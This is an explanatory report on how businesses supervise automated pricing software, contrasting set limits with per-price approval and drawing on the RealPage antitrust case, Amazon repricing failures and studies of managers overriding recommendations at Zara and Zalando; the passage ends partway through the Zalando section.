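# Setting limits or approving each price: two ways to supervise automated pricing

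## How pricing software is supervised

Revenue-management software forecasts demand for what a business sells and recommends or sets prices. Airlines used it first. RealPage, a Texas company that sells such software to landlords, says it reached apartment rental in the early 2000s, and hotels and online sellers now use similar tools. A landlord's system may produce a new price every night for each kind of apartment in a building, while a hotel's may reprice each kind of room several times a day for every date in the coming year.

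Someone at the business is still accountable for those prices, and there are two main ways to supervise the software. The user can choose limits and strategy settings and let the software set prices within them without approval. Or the user can accept or reject each price the software recommends before it takes effect.

Approving every price takes much more work than setting limits. Consider an apartment building with ten floor plans. Each floor plan is a group of similar apartments, such as all the one-bedrooms of a certain size, that receives one base price recommendation. A manager who approves every recommendation makes ten decisions a day, or about 300 a month. A manager who sets limits might keep five settings for the whole building (a target occupancy, a lowest and a highest rent, and the largest change allowed in a day and in a week) and review them monthly. If each floor plan gets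 its own lowest and highest rent, there are 23 settings. These counts don't establish which manager has more control over the rents, because a manager can click "accept" 300 times a month without evaluating any of the recommendations.

This report often refers to RealPage because its software is unusually well documented. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes RealPage as the largest provider of commercial revenue-management software for ordinary apartment buildings in the United States. It has three products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) is the successor to YieldStar and shares much of its code. Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017, relies mainly on landlords to type in information about competitors.

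The fullest public description of AIRM and YieldStar comes from a hostile source, the antitrust complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage consented to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial or an admission by either side, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The complaint's account of the software therefore remains an allegation, but it is detailed and draws on RealPage's own training material.

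### One price, from sales data to listing

Follow the one-bedroom floor plan in the example building, which rented at $2,000 yesterday.

Some of the work behind a price is done months before the price is set. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage trains AIRM's models on records from many buildings and generally retrains them three to four times a year. One model estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and two others estimate how likely a tenant whose lease is ending is to renew. The Department of Justice calls this stage model training and distinguishes it from runtime operation, when the finished models are used to price a particular building.

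Each night, the software takes in the building's latest leases and applications and forecasts how many apartments will fall vacant and how many applications will arrive. It then compares actual leasing on each floor plan with the forecast. If the two differ, it calculates a new rent using an estimated response curve, which shows how many leases the floor plan would gain or lose at each possible rent. Suppose the one-bedrooms are leasing faster than forecast and the curve shows that a slightly higher rent would reduce demand only a little. The software then issues a *recommendation* of $2,050. A recommendation is the price the software proposes for one item on one day.

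RealPage and the Department of Justice disagree about how much data from rival landlords went into these steps. RealPage says its system puts the building's own supply and demand first, uses only aggregated rent data from other properties, and cannot see their availability. The Department of Justice alleges that competitors' private data, including their future vacancies, entered nearly every step. This matters to anyone supervising the software, because a manager can hardly judge a recommendation without knowing what went into it.

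In the morning, the property manager can accept the recommended $2,050, keep yesterday's $2,000, or enter another figure. If the landlord has switched on *auto-accept*, a feature that automatically applies recommendations within set limits, the $2,050 may take effect without anyone reviewing it.

The software then turns the $2,050 floor plan price into a price for each apartment by adjusting for amenities such as a good view or a washer and dryer, how long the apartment has stood empty, and when a new lease would end. This produces a matrix with one price for each combination of move-in date and lease length, and leasing staff quote from that.

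Hotel software works in much the same way, but faster. Mews, a hotel-software company, forecasts demand for the next 365 days from past and current bookings, expected cancellations and market data. Its software then simulates demand at different prices for each room type and delivers recommendations three times a day or, for hotels that use the real-time mode, as soon as the data change. Mews includes the hotel's minimum and maximum price in the calculation, so the manager never receives a recommendation outside them. But AIRM applies its auto-accept limits after the calculation, so a recommendation beyond them still appears and someone can look at it.

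A tool for online sellers can change prices without recommending them first. With Amazon's *Automate pricing*, a free tool for merchants on its marketplace, the seller picks a rule, such as matching the lowest price, sets a minimum price and optionally a maximum, and starts the repricing. The tool then adjusts prices, usually in under 15 minutes.

### Where a person can act

A person can step into this sequence before the run, at the output, on each item, or afterwards.

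*Strategy settings* apply before the run and change the software's goal, and so change the recommendations themselves. A landlord can configure RealPage's software to fill a building quickly at lower rents, or to hold out for higher rents and accept more vacancies. One setting in AIRM is sustainable capacity, the number of units in a floor plan that the landlord wants to lease. Hotel tools have blunter settings. Mews lets a manager shift all recommendations up or down by a percentage. RoomPriceGenie offers five levels of "aggressiveness", from very low, where prices mostly follow the market, to very high, where they climb steeply as the hotel fills.

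A *limit* applies to the software's output, restricting which prices or price changes take effect without a person. The *floor* and *ceiling* are the lowest and highest prices allowed, and a *change limit* is the largest rise or fall allowed in a stated period. If a manager wants a fuller building, raising sustainable capacity, which is a strategy setting, tends to lower every night's recommendation. Lowering the ceiling to $2,020 affects only recommendations above that price, so it makes no difference tonight if the recommendation is $1,990.

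Limits can be quite detailed. Mews' *How to set up or change the minimum and maximum price boundaries* describes a default range for each room category, up to ten seasonal ranges that recur every year, and separate ranges for single dates. Companies can also layer limits. Hospitality Technology's *Duetto Launches Enterprise Rate Guidelines Feature for Hotels* describes a system in which senior staff set pricing guidelines by brand and region, and hotel managers adjust prices within them.

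The Department of Justice alleges that AIRM and YieldStar came with preset auto-accept limits on price changes of 3% a day and 8% a week. On a $2,000 rent, the daily limit is $60, so a recommendation of $2,050 would be accepted automatically. A recommendation of $2,100 would wait for a person to review it, unless the landlord had enabled *partial auto-accept*, which moves the price as far as the limit permits, here to $2,060. The limit would then be a *binding limit*, meaning that it changes the price that would otherwise have taken effect. A wide limit may not bind for weeks, during which the model and the strategy settings together determine the rent.

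*Approval* is a person's decision to accept one recommendation before it takes effect. An *override* replaces the recommendation with another price. Keeping yesterday's price is also an override, because the recommended change does not happen. Like RealPage's software, ApartmentIQ's apartment-pricing system, *Daylight*, lets the property manager accept the recommended rent, keep yesterday's or enter a different one. Daylight also lets the manager add a note explaining the choice.

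The argument for approving each price is that people at the building have facts the model lacks. RealPage's examples are road construction, apartments that are not ready and a new complex across the street. It expects customers to follow 80–95% of recommendations over time. For a building with ten floor plans, each with one recommendation a day, that means setting a different price between once every two days and twice a day. In its complaint, the Department of Justice puts average acceptance for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 at 40–50%, counting a final price within 1% of the recommendation as accepted, though this may not measure the same thing as RealPage's figure.

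Users can also approve prices in bulk. Mews explains each recommendation under a "More info" button, and it also has a button that accepts everything on the list. AIRM and YieldStar have bulk acceptance too. So the ten daily approvals in the example building can be ten separate judgments or a single click, and a record of accepted prices alone would not show which.

A business can use both designs. In *exception review*, prices inside the limits pass automatically and the rest go to a person. Mews offers a variation in which hotels can switch off Autopilot, its auto-accept feature, for chosen dates or for the last days before arrival, so that staff handle those prices themselves. Mews claims in an announcement on Hotel Tech Report, *Mews Accelerates AI-Powered Revenue Growth with Atomize Integration*, that Autopilot automates pricing for 70% of the users of its pricing engine. This is the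 vendor's own figure, but if it is roughly right, only a minority of those hotels approve each price.

The last form of supervision is *audit*, which means checking prices after they have taken effect. Amazon gives sellers a detailed 30-day history to compare with their sales reports. Marriott's *One Yield version 2 Update* (2018) mentions a dashboard on which companies that manage franchised hotels could see how often users overrode the system. RealPage's settlement provides for outside audits by a monitor and gives the government a right to inspect the software's code. An audit can lead to better settings, but it comes too late to change prices already charged. This is a bigger problem for apartments than for hotels, because a badly priced hotel room affects only a night or two, while the most common American lease runs for 12 months.

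### Two things called guardrails

The trade uses "guardrail" for both the user's rules and the vendor's. ScanLister's *Min/Max Price Settings Guide*, written for online sellers, applies the word to the seller's own minimum and maximum prices. Dorn's *Daylight*, a guide to ApartmentIQ's system, uses "Auto-Acceptance Guardrails" for an optional setting that approves recommendations within daily and weekly limits. In the RealPage case, the word refers to special rules inside AIRM and YieldStar that override the model's ordinary output. One of these rules raises the recommended rent once a floor plan reaches its target occupancy. The Department of Justice alleges that another is a mode that landlords could not turn off.

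A *limit* is a rule the user sets, and a *vendor guardrail* is a rule the vendor builds in. Both can act on the same price. For example, if the one-bedrooms reach their target occupancy, a vendor guardrail might raise the recommendation from $2,050 to $2,200, and the landlord's 3% limit would then keep the $2,200 from taking effect automatically. A manager who sees only the $2,200 recommendation could easily mistake it for the model's estimate of what renters will pay.

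When a seller sets no limit, a vendor's rule sometimes takes its place. A seller who sets no maximum price can leave it to Amazon to keep offers from "going significantly higher than recent prices". The seller then has a ceiling of sorts, but didn't choose the number and, from that wording, can't tell exactly what it is.

### Three tests of real control

RealPage states in *Smarter Revenue Management for Multifamily Operations* that "Customers always have the final say". The Department of Justice says that a landlord who enables auto-accept "functionally delegates pricing authority to RealPage" within the daily and weekly limits. Both descriptions could fit the same building, because the right to refuse a price is only one part of controlling it. Three questions help to assess that control, whether the landlord sets limits or approves each price.

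An override button is good evidence that a user can change the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the user controls every part of the price. Suppose the manager of the example building rejects all ten recommendations one morning and keeps every floor plan at $2,000. This changes the rents, but the software still converts the manager's ten figures into prices for individual apartments. According to the Department of Justice, it adds premiums at that stage to leases that would end when too many others do. The premiums apply whether or not the manager accepted the recommendation, and the landlord cannot adjust the threshold that influences when they start.

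*Does the user know enough to do so?* Someone approving a price needs to know roughly why it moved and whether the building has a feature that is missing from the data. Someone setting limits needs to know how the software behaves over weeks and how often a given limit would restrict the price. Vendors' explanations do not always help. RoomPriceGenie's help page recommends "Standard" aggressiveness and follows this with a sentence about ignoring the hotel's occupancy completely, which its own table of levels contradicts. The sentence is probably in the wrong place, but a hotelier who took it at face value would think the setting does the opposite of what it does.

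*Who chose the starting settings?* A user who never opens the settings page gets the vendor's defaults. RoomPriceGenie labels its middle level "if in doubt, use this", which is reasonable advice, but it means the vendor picks the strategy for unsure hotels that follow it. When a manager approves each price, the recommendation is the default, because it takes effect if a busy manager simply clicks "accept". A landlord who turns on auto-accept with the 3% and 8% presets may understand both numbers and be free to change them, but RealPage still chose how large a rent change can go through unseen.

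## How price limits and change limits work

The rule behind a floor and a ceiling fits on one line:

price = min(ceiling, max(floor, recommendation))

The software first takes the larger of the floor and the recommendation, so a recommendation below the floor rises to it. It then takes the smaller of that result and the ceiling. Suppose the manager of the example building sets a floor of $1,900 and a ceiling of $2,200 for the one-bedrooms. A recommendation of $2,050 passes unchanged, $1,850 becomes $1,900, and $2,300 becomes $2,200. AccelerList's *What are pricing rules*, a help page for online merchants, gives a similar example in which the calculated price is $4.50, the seller's minimum is $5.99, and the software uses $5.99.

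A change limit follows the same rule, except that the software recalculates the floor and ceiling each day from yesterday's price. With a limit of 3% in either direction:

price = min(1.03 × yesterday's price, max(0.97 × yesterday's price, recommendation))

Under a daily change limit of 3%, if yesterday's rent was $2,000, today's can be anything from $1,940 to $2,060. If today's rent is $2,060, tomorrow's can be anything from about $1,998 to $2,122. Most of the weaknesses of change limits arise because the allowed range moves with the price.

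Sellers often use price limits and change limits together, and the order in which they are applied can affect the final price. Hippo Link's *Adjust, Limit & Guard*, the manual of a repricing tool for trading cards, puts the change limit first and the floor and ceiling last. Suppose a card is priced at $10, and its owner raises the floor to $12 because replacements now cost more, but leaves the largest allowed rise at 10% per run. The change limit allows $11, and the floor then raises the price to $12. In the opposite order, the tool would list the card at $11, below the floor.

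Later steps in the calculation can also push a price past its limit. Quicklizard, which sells pricing software to retailers, checks limits before it rounds the price and runs any final custom functions, and it warns users that the result may break the limits. If a ceiling brings a price down to $47 and the retailer rounds up to the next price ending in 9, shoppers pay $49. AIRM may have a similar gap, because it adjusts prices for individual apartments after the floor plan price is final. A 3% limit on the floor plan price therefore doesn't guarantee that an apartment's rent moves by 3% or less.

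### When a recommendation falls outside the limit

Both formulas above *clip* the price, which means they move it to the nearest allowed value. Software can instead keep yesterday's price or send the recommendation to a person.

In an example from the Department of Justice, the software recommends a 5% increase when the daily limit is 4%. For the $2,000 one-bedroom, the recommended rent would be $2,100. Ordinary auto-accept leaves that decision to the property manager, while partial auto-accept raises the rent to $2,080 without requiring review.

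The two settings diverge further over several days. Suppose the rent is $2,000 and the software keeps recommending $2,400, a 20% increase. Under ordinary auto-accept, the rent stays at $2,000 until the manager decides. Under partial auto-accept, it rises to $2,080, $2,163, $2,250 and $2,340, and reaches $2,400 on the fifth day. An 8% weekly limit would delay the full increase until the third week but wouldn't prevent it. A manager who would have seen the 20% increase under ordinary auto-accept may never see the smaller increases that add up to it under partial auto-accept.

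The best response depends on why the recommendation was so far outside the limit. If the market has moved, clipping moves the price part of the way to the new level while the manager is busy. If the cause is a data error, clipping could move the price 4% in the wrong direction, so holding yesterday's price is safer. A person can find out the cause, but yesterday's price usually stays in place until they do, so a slow review has the same effect as a rule to hold the price.

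Quicklizard lets the retailer choose among holding, clipping and moving on to the next pricing rule. If the software can't calculate a floor because a figure is missing from the product's record, it keeps the current price and displays a message naming the missing figure. This is more cautious than letting the new price through unchecked.

RevControl's *How to Set Maximum Price Limits and Receive Warnings in the System* describes hotel pricing software that won't automatically publish a suggested price above the hotel's maximum. It may still display the suggestion for staff to review, for example when competitors' prices have pushed it up. The same maximum triggers a warning when an employee types in a higher price, perhaps by misplacing a decimal point, so it is useful even to a hotel that approves every price by hand.

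Amazon treats suspected pricing errors more harshly, by taking the item off sale. The merchant then has to confirm or correct the listing's details before selling the item again. Amazon bases its default price limits on a product's sales history and doesn't disclose them. RepricerExpress, which sells repricing software to Amazon merchants, advises them to set their own minimum and maximum price for each product to avoid removals.

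### Speed and level

Change limits restrict how fast a price moves but not how far it can eventually go. The table shows the $2,000 rent over time if the software recommends the largest allowed increase every time. It assumes that each week's 8% limit is calculated from the rent at the end of the previous week.

| After | 3% a day | 3% a day and 8% a week | Both, with a $2,200 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
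| 1 day | $2,060 | $2,060 | $2,060 |
| 1 week | $2,460 | $2,160 | $2,160 |
| 2 weeks | $3,025 | $2,333 | $2,200 |
| 4 weeks | $4,576 | $2,721 | $2,200 |

Seven daily rises of 3% would raise the rent by 23% rather than 21%, because each one starts from a higher rent. The weekly limit takes effect on the third day and holds the rent to $2,160 for the first week. But each new week starts from the previous week's rent, so the rent can be 36% higher after four weeks without breaking either limit, and only the ceiling restricts how high it can eventually go.

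Four weekly increases in a row at the maximum would be unusual, because the software ordinarily stops recommending higher rents once its response curve predicts that they would lose too many leases. But this safeguard depends on the model, and a manager sets limits partly in case the model is wrong.

Slower rises are more realistic, and change limits don't prevent them. The Department of Justice quotes a landlord who told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar, an average of about 2% a month. The preset limits would have allowed the whole rise in three weeks.

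The effect of a change limit also depends on the period it covers. Hippo Link limits the change per repricing run, so the protection depends on how often the seller runs the tool. In its worked example, a $10 card with a target of $7.60 and a largest fall of 15% drops to $8.50 on the first run, and it would reach $7.60 on the second. If the target were far lower, ten runs in a day could take the card below $2. Weekly limits have a similar problem if the count restarts every Monday. A rent can rise 8% at the end of one week and another 8% by Wednesday of the next, for a total of nearly 17% in six days. A limit over any seven consecutive days would prevent that.

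One repricing vendor keeps price changes from compounding by limiting how far prices can move from a fixed starting price. Its help page, *Will my prices be at some point stabilize*, describes two bands. The first keeps daily prices within 5% of the model's price for the week, and the second keeps them within 20% of the price the seller charged when it signed up. The second band is a floor and a ceiling written as percentages, so an item that started at $2,000 can't go above $2,400, however many weeks pass, unless someone changes the setting.

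Change limits also delay price cuts when demand falls. Suppose demand collapses and the right rent for the one-bedrooms is now $1,600. With partial auto-accept and an 8% weekly limit, the rent falls to $1,840 in the first week, $1,693 in the second, and $1,600 in the third. The apartments may stand empty in the meantime unless the manager steps in.

### Limits tied to competitors' prices

A fixed ceiling limits how high a price can go, but somebody has to keep it up to date. If comparable apartments now rent for $2,400, a ceiling of $2,200 sets the rent instead of acting as a safeguard. One solution is to tie the limit to a figure that changes by itself. Adobe's *Intelligent Repricing Rule* lets an Amazon seller take the ceiling from a field in the product's record, such as the manufacturer's suggested retail price. Other tools use competitors' prices.

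Signals, a hotel system, sets its base limits as percentages of the median competitor's price. With a minimum of −20% and a maximum of +10%, a hotel whose competitors charge a median of $150 can charge between $120 and $165. If a festival pushes the median up to $200, the range automatically becomes $160 to $220. This keeps the hotel from selling out cheaply when competitors raise their prices, as it might with a fixed ceiling.

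However, such a limit gives no protection when the whole market moves the wrong way, or when competitors base their prices on each other's. If two buildings each cap their rent at 10% above the other's, and the second charges $2,000, the first can charge $2,200 and the second can then charge $2,420. They can keep raising rents this way indefinitely without breaking either limit. Signals also has fixed minimum and maximum rates for each room type. The linked limits keep the hotel's rates near its competitors', but only within this fixed range.

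RealPage, a software vendor, built limits based on competitors' rents into its own pricing software. The Department of Justice alleges that two of its products, AIRM and YieldStar, calculate a range of rents for each floor plan from competitors' actual leases, smoothed over time. The bottom of the range is a "hard floor", below which the software never recommends a rent. The top is a "soft ceiling", which recommendations can exceed. If the range is $1,900 to $2,300, the software raises a calculated rent of $1,850 to $1,900 but leaves one of $2,350 unchanged.

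A floor of this kind rises whenever the cheapest competitors raise their rents. If those competitors use the same software, their rents depend in turn on a floor that includes their neighbors' rents. The Department of Justice describes this as a feedback effect. The landlord with the 25% rise also told RealPage that it had brought competitors' rents up with its own, but this is one customer's claim, quoted by the government's lawyers, and rents may have been rising anyway. Whether or not the claim is true, the floor works the same way. It can't keep a market's rents up by itself, but it does stop the software from advising any one building to undercut all the others.

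In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon accidentally ran a purer version of the experiment. Michael Eisen describes it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his biology lab at Berkeley went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and found used copies starting at $35.54 and two new copies starting at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the page for days and worked out both sellers' rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath slightly undercut its rival, bordeebook, by setting its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Each rule is sensible enough alone, but together they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every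 day.

The more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57 when Eisen spotted the pattern. Eight more rounds of increases at the same rate bring it to $23.7 million, which closely matches the peak he saw on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, presumably because a person had finally looked at them. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported the episode a week later, relying on Eisen's account.

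Neither seller's rule had what Eisen calls a sanity check on the price. If the climb began near $135 and continued at the same rate throughout, it took about 51 days. A fixed ceiling of $1,000 on either copy would have stopped it on the ninth day. A change limit of 10% a day on bordeebook's copy would have slowed the climb to about four months, but the price would still have ended up just as high.

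### What passes inside the limits

Recommendations can be wrong every day without breaking a limit. Suppose an error in the model adds 0.2% each day to a one-bedroom rent that starts at $2,000. The rent rises by $4 on the first day and about 1.4% over the first week, well within a daily limit of 3% and a weekly limit of 8%. After 30 days it is $2,124, still below a ceiling of $2,200, so a manager who checks only the prices that break a limit would not have checked any of these.

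The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage built roughly this kind of bias into its software through a vendor guardrail called the "governor". If the model calculates that today's best rent will bring in more revenue than the day before, the software recommends that rent. If it calculates that revenue will fall, the software recommends the recent average rent instead, even if a lower one would be better. As a result, the software recommends increases in full but reduces or blocks many cuts. The complaint also describes a 5% cap on recommended increases in some circumstances, which limits each increase but doesn't remove the bias.

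A manager who suspected such a bias could set uneven limits. Hippo Link, for instance, has separate boxes for the largest rise and the largest fall, so a seller could allow cuts of 10% and rises of only 1%. This would slow the drift but not stop it, and it would not add price cuts that the software failed to recommend.

A pricing tool can also be biased toward its minimum price. In a post on Amazon's seller forum, *Automate pricing going straight to minimum price*, an anonymous merchant complained that Amazon's free repricing tool had put a new item straight to its £35.99 minimum. The maximum was £39.99 and the next cheapest offer was £45.99, so by the merchant's account even the maximum would have been the lowest price on the page. Another seller replied that this was probably by design, since low prices suit Amazon, but offered no evidence. A badly chosen pricing rule could equally have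 been the cause. The tool stayed within the merchant's limits, but the merchant still lost up to £4 a sale.

Similarly, wrong inputs get through because limits test the price and not the data behind it. According to the Department of Justice, one prominent RealPage client asked why the software was comparing its building with properties more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five miles. RealPage answered that without the distant properties, the building would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for AIRM to recommend increases. The resulting rents might well have stayed within any floor, ceiling or change limit the landlord had set, but the client found the problem by looking at the list of comparable buildings.

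Limits can also go out of date. AccelerList's *How to Choose the Right Min & Max Price* tells sellers to base their minimum price on their costs. An item that costs $5, with $6 in fees and $3 of profit, gets a minimum of $14. If the supplier's price rises to $7 and the seller forgets to update the minimum, the software can sell the item for a profit of only $1. If the supplier's price rises by another $2, the software can sell at a loss. Recurring seasonal ranges in Mews save work, but last year's Christmas maximum applies again this Christmas unless somebody edits it, and a season set around Easter covers the wrong days the next year because the date of Easter changes.

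Strategy settings are the easiest of these to miss, because the user changes them deliberately. In Signals, the base adjustment sets the hotel's usual position against the competitor median, from 75% below to 100% above. With a median of $150, moving the base from −10% to +5% raises the starting rate from $135 to $157.50, an increase of nearly 17% on every date it covers. Both rates are within the $120 to $165 range, so the limits don't affect either one, and a manager who watches only the limits can miss a colleague's change to the strategy.

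### When the floor itself fails

In all these cases the limits at least worked as their users had set them, but in December 2014 they didn't. At about 7 p.m. on Friday the 12th, RepricerExpress began sending wrong prices to Amazon's British site, and merchants' goods went on sale for as little as a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that one video-game retailer had shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for £146.59. A seller quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock in two hours.

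In a statement published by ChannelX (2014), RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said that new prices were correct again within about an hour of the first report. Restoring the old prices took a few more hours. Amazon canceled most of the orders. Merchants who paid Amazon to store and ship their goods lost the most, because Amazon's warehouses sent out many parcels before the merchants knew anything was wrong. One merchant commented under the ChannelX article that its own packers check the price on each order and would have stopped the mispriced ones.

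Richard Stubbings, a columnist, wrote in Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing* that the software was never supposed to go below the seller's minimum, but that this safeguard had somehow been "ignored". Doherty promised to investigate, but Channel 4 News found that the cause of the failure was still unclear three days later. The software may have lost the minimums, skipped the check, or changed the prices after checking them, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

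Amazon's own checks for pricing errors were a second safeguard, but many sellers may have switched them off. Amazon's British site let a seller opt out of all the price-error rules with a single preference. EcommerceBytes reported that, by coincidence, Amazon had told merchants only the week before that it would end this opt-out on January 14, 2015. From then on, a merchant would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept Amazon's default rules. Doherty urged merchants to leave Amazon's alerts on, which suggests that some of the affected sellers had opted out, though he gave no number.

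Unlike the minimum in RepricerExpress, Amazon's check ran on another company's system. This was an advantage because when one program both calculates a price and tests it against the floor, a single fault can break both. Pricing a £40 game at a penny is a cut of more than 99.9%, so it would fail almost any independent test, including a very loose change limit. Shmuli Goldberg of Feedvisor, a rival repricing company with an interest in the matter, told EcommerceBytes that sellers should choose software that checks prices two or three times before sending them to Amazon. A similar failure at a repricing service had reportedly hit about 100 merchants in 2012.

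Independent limits take work to maintain. A ChannelX reader pointed out that a merchant with thousands of listings would need weeks to enter the minimums by hand, although a bulk upload might be quicker. The two sets of limits can also come to differ. In the Amazon forum thread *Potential Low Pricing Error*, a merchant posting as Seller_9kRbDOuWBXqDB found that Amazon had flagged several items whose minimum prices in its system didn't match those in the merchant's repricing tool. The merchant didn't know where Amazon's figures had come from.

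## How approval of each recommendation works

When a business approves each price, a recommendation has no effect until a person accepts it. That person can catch errors that keep the price within set limits, such as comparing a building with the wrong ones or raising the rent by a few dollars a day. Whether they catch these errors depends largely on how much time they have and how easy it is to reject a recommendation.

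### The daily review

The Department of Justice describes the routine at buildings that use AIRM or YieldStar. Each morning, the property manager accepts or overrides the recommendation for each floor plan, for both new leases and renewals. RealPage asks managers to finish by 9:30 a.m. One of its pricing advisors then accepts the agreed prices within an hour and takes any dispute to the property manager's regional manager. Some landlords use their own staff as advisors once RealPage has trained and certified them.

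Suppose the one-bedrooms in the example building rented for $2,000 yesterday and the software recommends $2,050. The manager knows the city will start digging up the street outside on Monday. She expects fewer visitors, so she keeps the rent at $2,000. If she thought that was still too high, she could enter $1,960. If she knew of nothing unusual, she would probably accept the $2,050.

The roadworks would eventually show up in the software's data. Fewer people would apply, leasing would fall behind the forecast, and the recommendation would come down. The manager's knowledge therefore lets the building adjust its price perhaps a week or two sooner. Once the recommendation has fallen, a manager who keeps taking off another $50 for the roadworks is counting them twice.

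People who are given this power may not use it. A pharmacy chain let its store managers change prices, and *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* found that they took two months to start.

### What a reviewer needs

If the manager of the example building starts at 9 a.m., she has three minutes for each of her ten floor plans. That is enough to look at recent leases and perhaps ask a colleague a question. A hotel manager has much less time per price. A hotel with five room types and prices for the next 365 days has 1,825 prices, and software that updates them three times a day can produce 5,475 recommendations a day. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take about 15 hours.

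Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied detailed records from hotels where software recommends room prices and a manager decides. They found that the effort of changing prices makes a real difference to what hotels charge. According to *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from Wagner's university (PLUS, in Salzburg), managers struggle because of the volume of recommendations. An unchanged price may therefore mean that the manager disagreed with the software, or only that she never got to the recommendation.

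A heavier workload can also change how people review recommendations. Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, uses software to recommend markdowns every week during its clearance sales, and a manager for each country can overrule it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analyzed the winter 2010 sale in 56 countries, where managers had hundreds of prices to set each week. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price in a product group raised the chance of an override by about 2.6 percentage points. In franchise countries, it lowered the chance by about 1.5 points, though this evidence is weaker. A busy reviewer may therefore fall back on old habits or let the software decide, instead of properly reviewing each recommendation.

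Reviewers also need information they can interpret. RealPage's software charts a floor plan's rent against competitors' rents, and landlords can ask RealPage to add buildings to the comparison or remove them. Zara's experience suggests that showing managers a score may not help much unless they have something to compare it with. In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers the revenue score that the software was designed to maximize, on a scale of 0 to 100. This made no clear difference to how often they followed the recommendations. A year later, Zara added each manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in own-store countries.

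Zara changed the screen for every country at once, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. The managers who had followed the software least changed the most, while those who had followed it most began to follow it slightly less. Some of that pattern could be ordinary variation from one sale to the next. Zara also wanted managers to accept more recommendations, which is a different aim from helping them judge each one.

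*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a budget hotel chain in China that found a conventional pricing model impractical, partly because hotel managers wouldn't act on a recommendation they couldn't explain. The replacement recommended an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on how much revenue the hotel had earned per room so far. These few choices fit in a table that managers could read. In a field experiment at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by an average of 11.8%. The trial showed that a system simple enough for managers to read can still raise revenue, but it didn't compare the table with a version they couldn't read, so we don't know how much of the gain came from their understanding it.

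Finally, refusing a recommendation should be about as easy as accepting it. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage made refusing much harder. Property managers could accept recommendations in bulk but had to override them one at a time. Every refusal, including a decision to keep yesterday's rent, required "specific business commentary". The manager had to name something the model couldn't account for, such as local construction, and not just prefer another price. Managers also knew that a pricing advisor would read the explanation. In the example building, refusing all ten recommendations would take ten separate decisions and ten written explanations, compared with one click to accept them.

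RealPage asked managers to explain refusals but not acceptances. Explanations can help the vendor improve the model, and having to write one may discourage managers from refusing out of habit. But wrongly accepting a recommended $2,050 can cost the building as much as wrongly refusing it, yet only refusing took extra work and could bring in the manager's boss. Asking managers to explain a random sample of acceptances would make the two choices more equal.

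### Reading an acceptance rate

The average acceptance rate among RealPage's customers was 40–50%. The company counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price is within 1% of it. According to the Department of Justice, nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. These figures don't show whether landlords made up their own minds, because the effect of a recommendation depends on what the manager would have charged without it.

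The table shows four possible outcomes when the software recommends $2,050.

| Rent the manager would have set unaided | Final rent | Counted as accepted? | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,050 | $2,050 | Yes | None |
| $1,950 | $2,050 | Yes | $100 higher |
| $1,950 | $2,020 | No | $70 higher |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | No | None |

In the first row, the manager would have chosen the same rent anyway. In the third, she rejects the recommendation but still raises the rent by $70 because of it. If all of a landlord's decisions were like the third row, its acceptance rate would be zero, but the software would still strongly influence its rents.

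The wider bands can also count a rejected recommendation as accepted. If the manager refuses the $2,050 and keeps yesterday's $2,000, the final rent is 2.4% below the recommendation and still counts toward the 60%. If the software had recommended only $2,015, keeping $2,000 would count as an acceptance under RealPage's own definition. A 5% band around $2,050 runs from about $1,948 to $2,153, which includes most rents a manager might plausibly charge on an ordinary day.

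The Department of Justice points out that a daily acceptance rate can hide influence that builds up over time. Suppose the software recommends a 1.5% increase every day for ten days and the manager accepts every second one. Each acceptance raises the rent from which the next recommendation starts, so the rent rises from $2,000 to about $2,155, even though her acceptance rate is only 50%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca faced the same difficulty at Zara. When a manager charged the recommended price, they couldn't tell whether she had been persuaded or had already planned to charge it. A landlord could find out by asking managers, on randomly chosen mornings, to enter their own choice of rent before they see the recommendation. Comparing the first rent with the final one would show how much the software changed it. This would add some work, but the landlord can't tell from the acceptance rate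 alone whether managers were persuaded, however carefully the vendor defines that rate.

### When overrides help and when they hurt

The effect of overrides on profit is easier to measure, because a company can block some of them at random and compare the results. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked.

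Zalando's software chooses a discount of 0–70% for each product in each country, and people override it only where they disagree. Category managers, who specialize in a small part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can make a discount deeper but not shallower, and they set the same discount in every country. Pricing managers then approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. During the study period, overrides applied to about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue.

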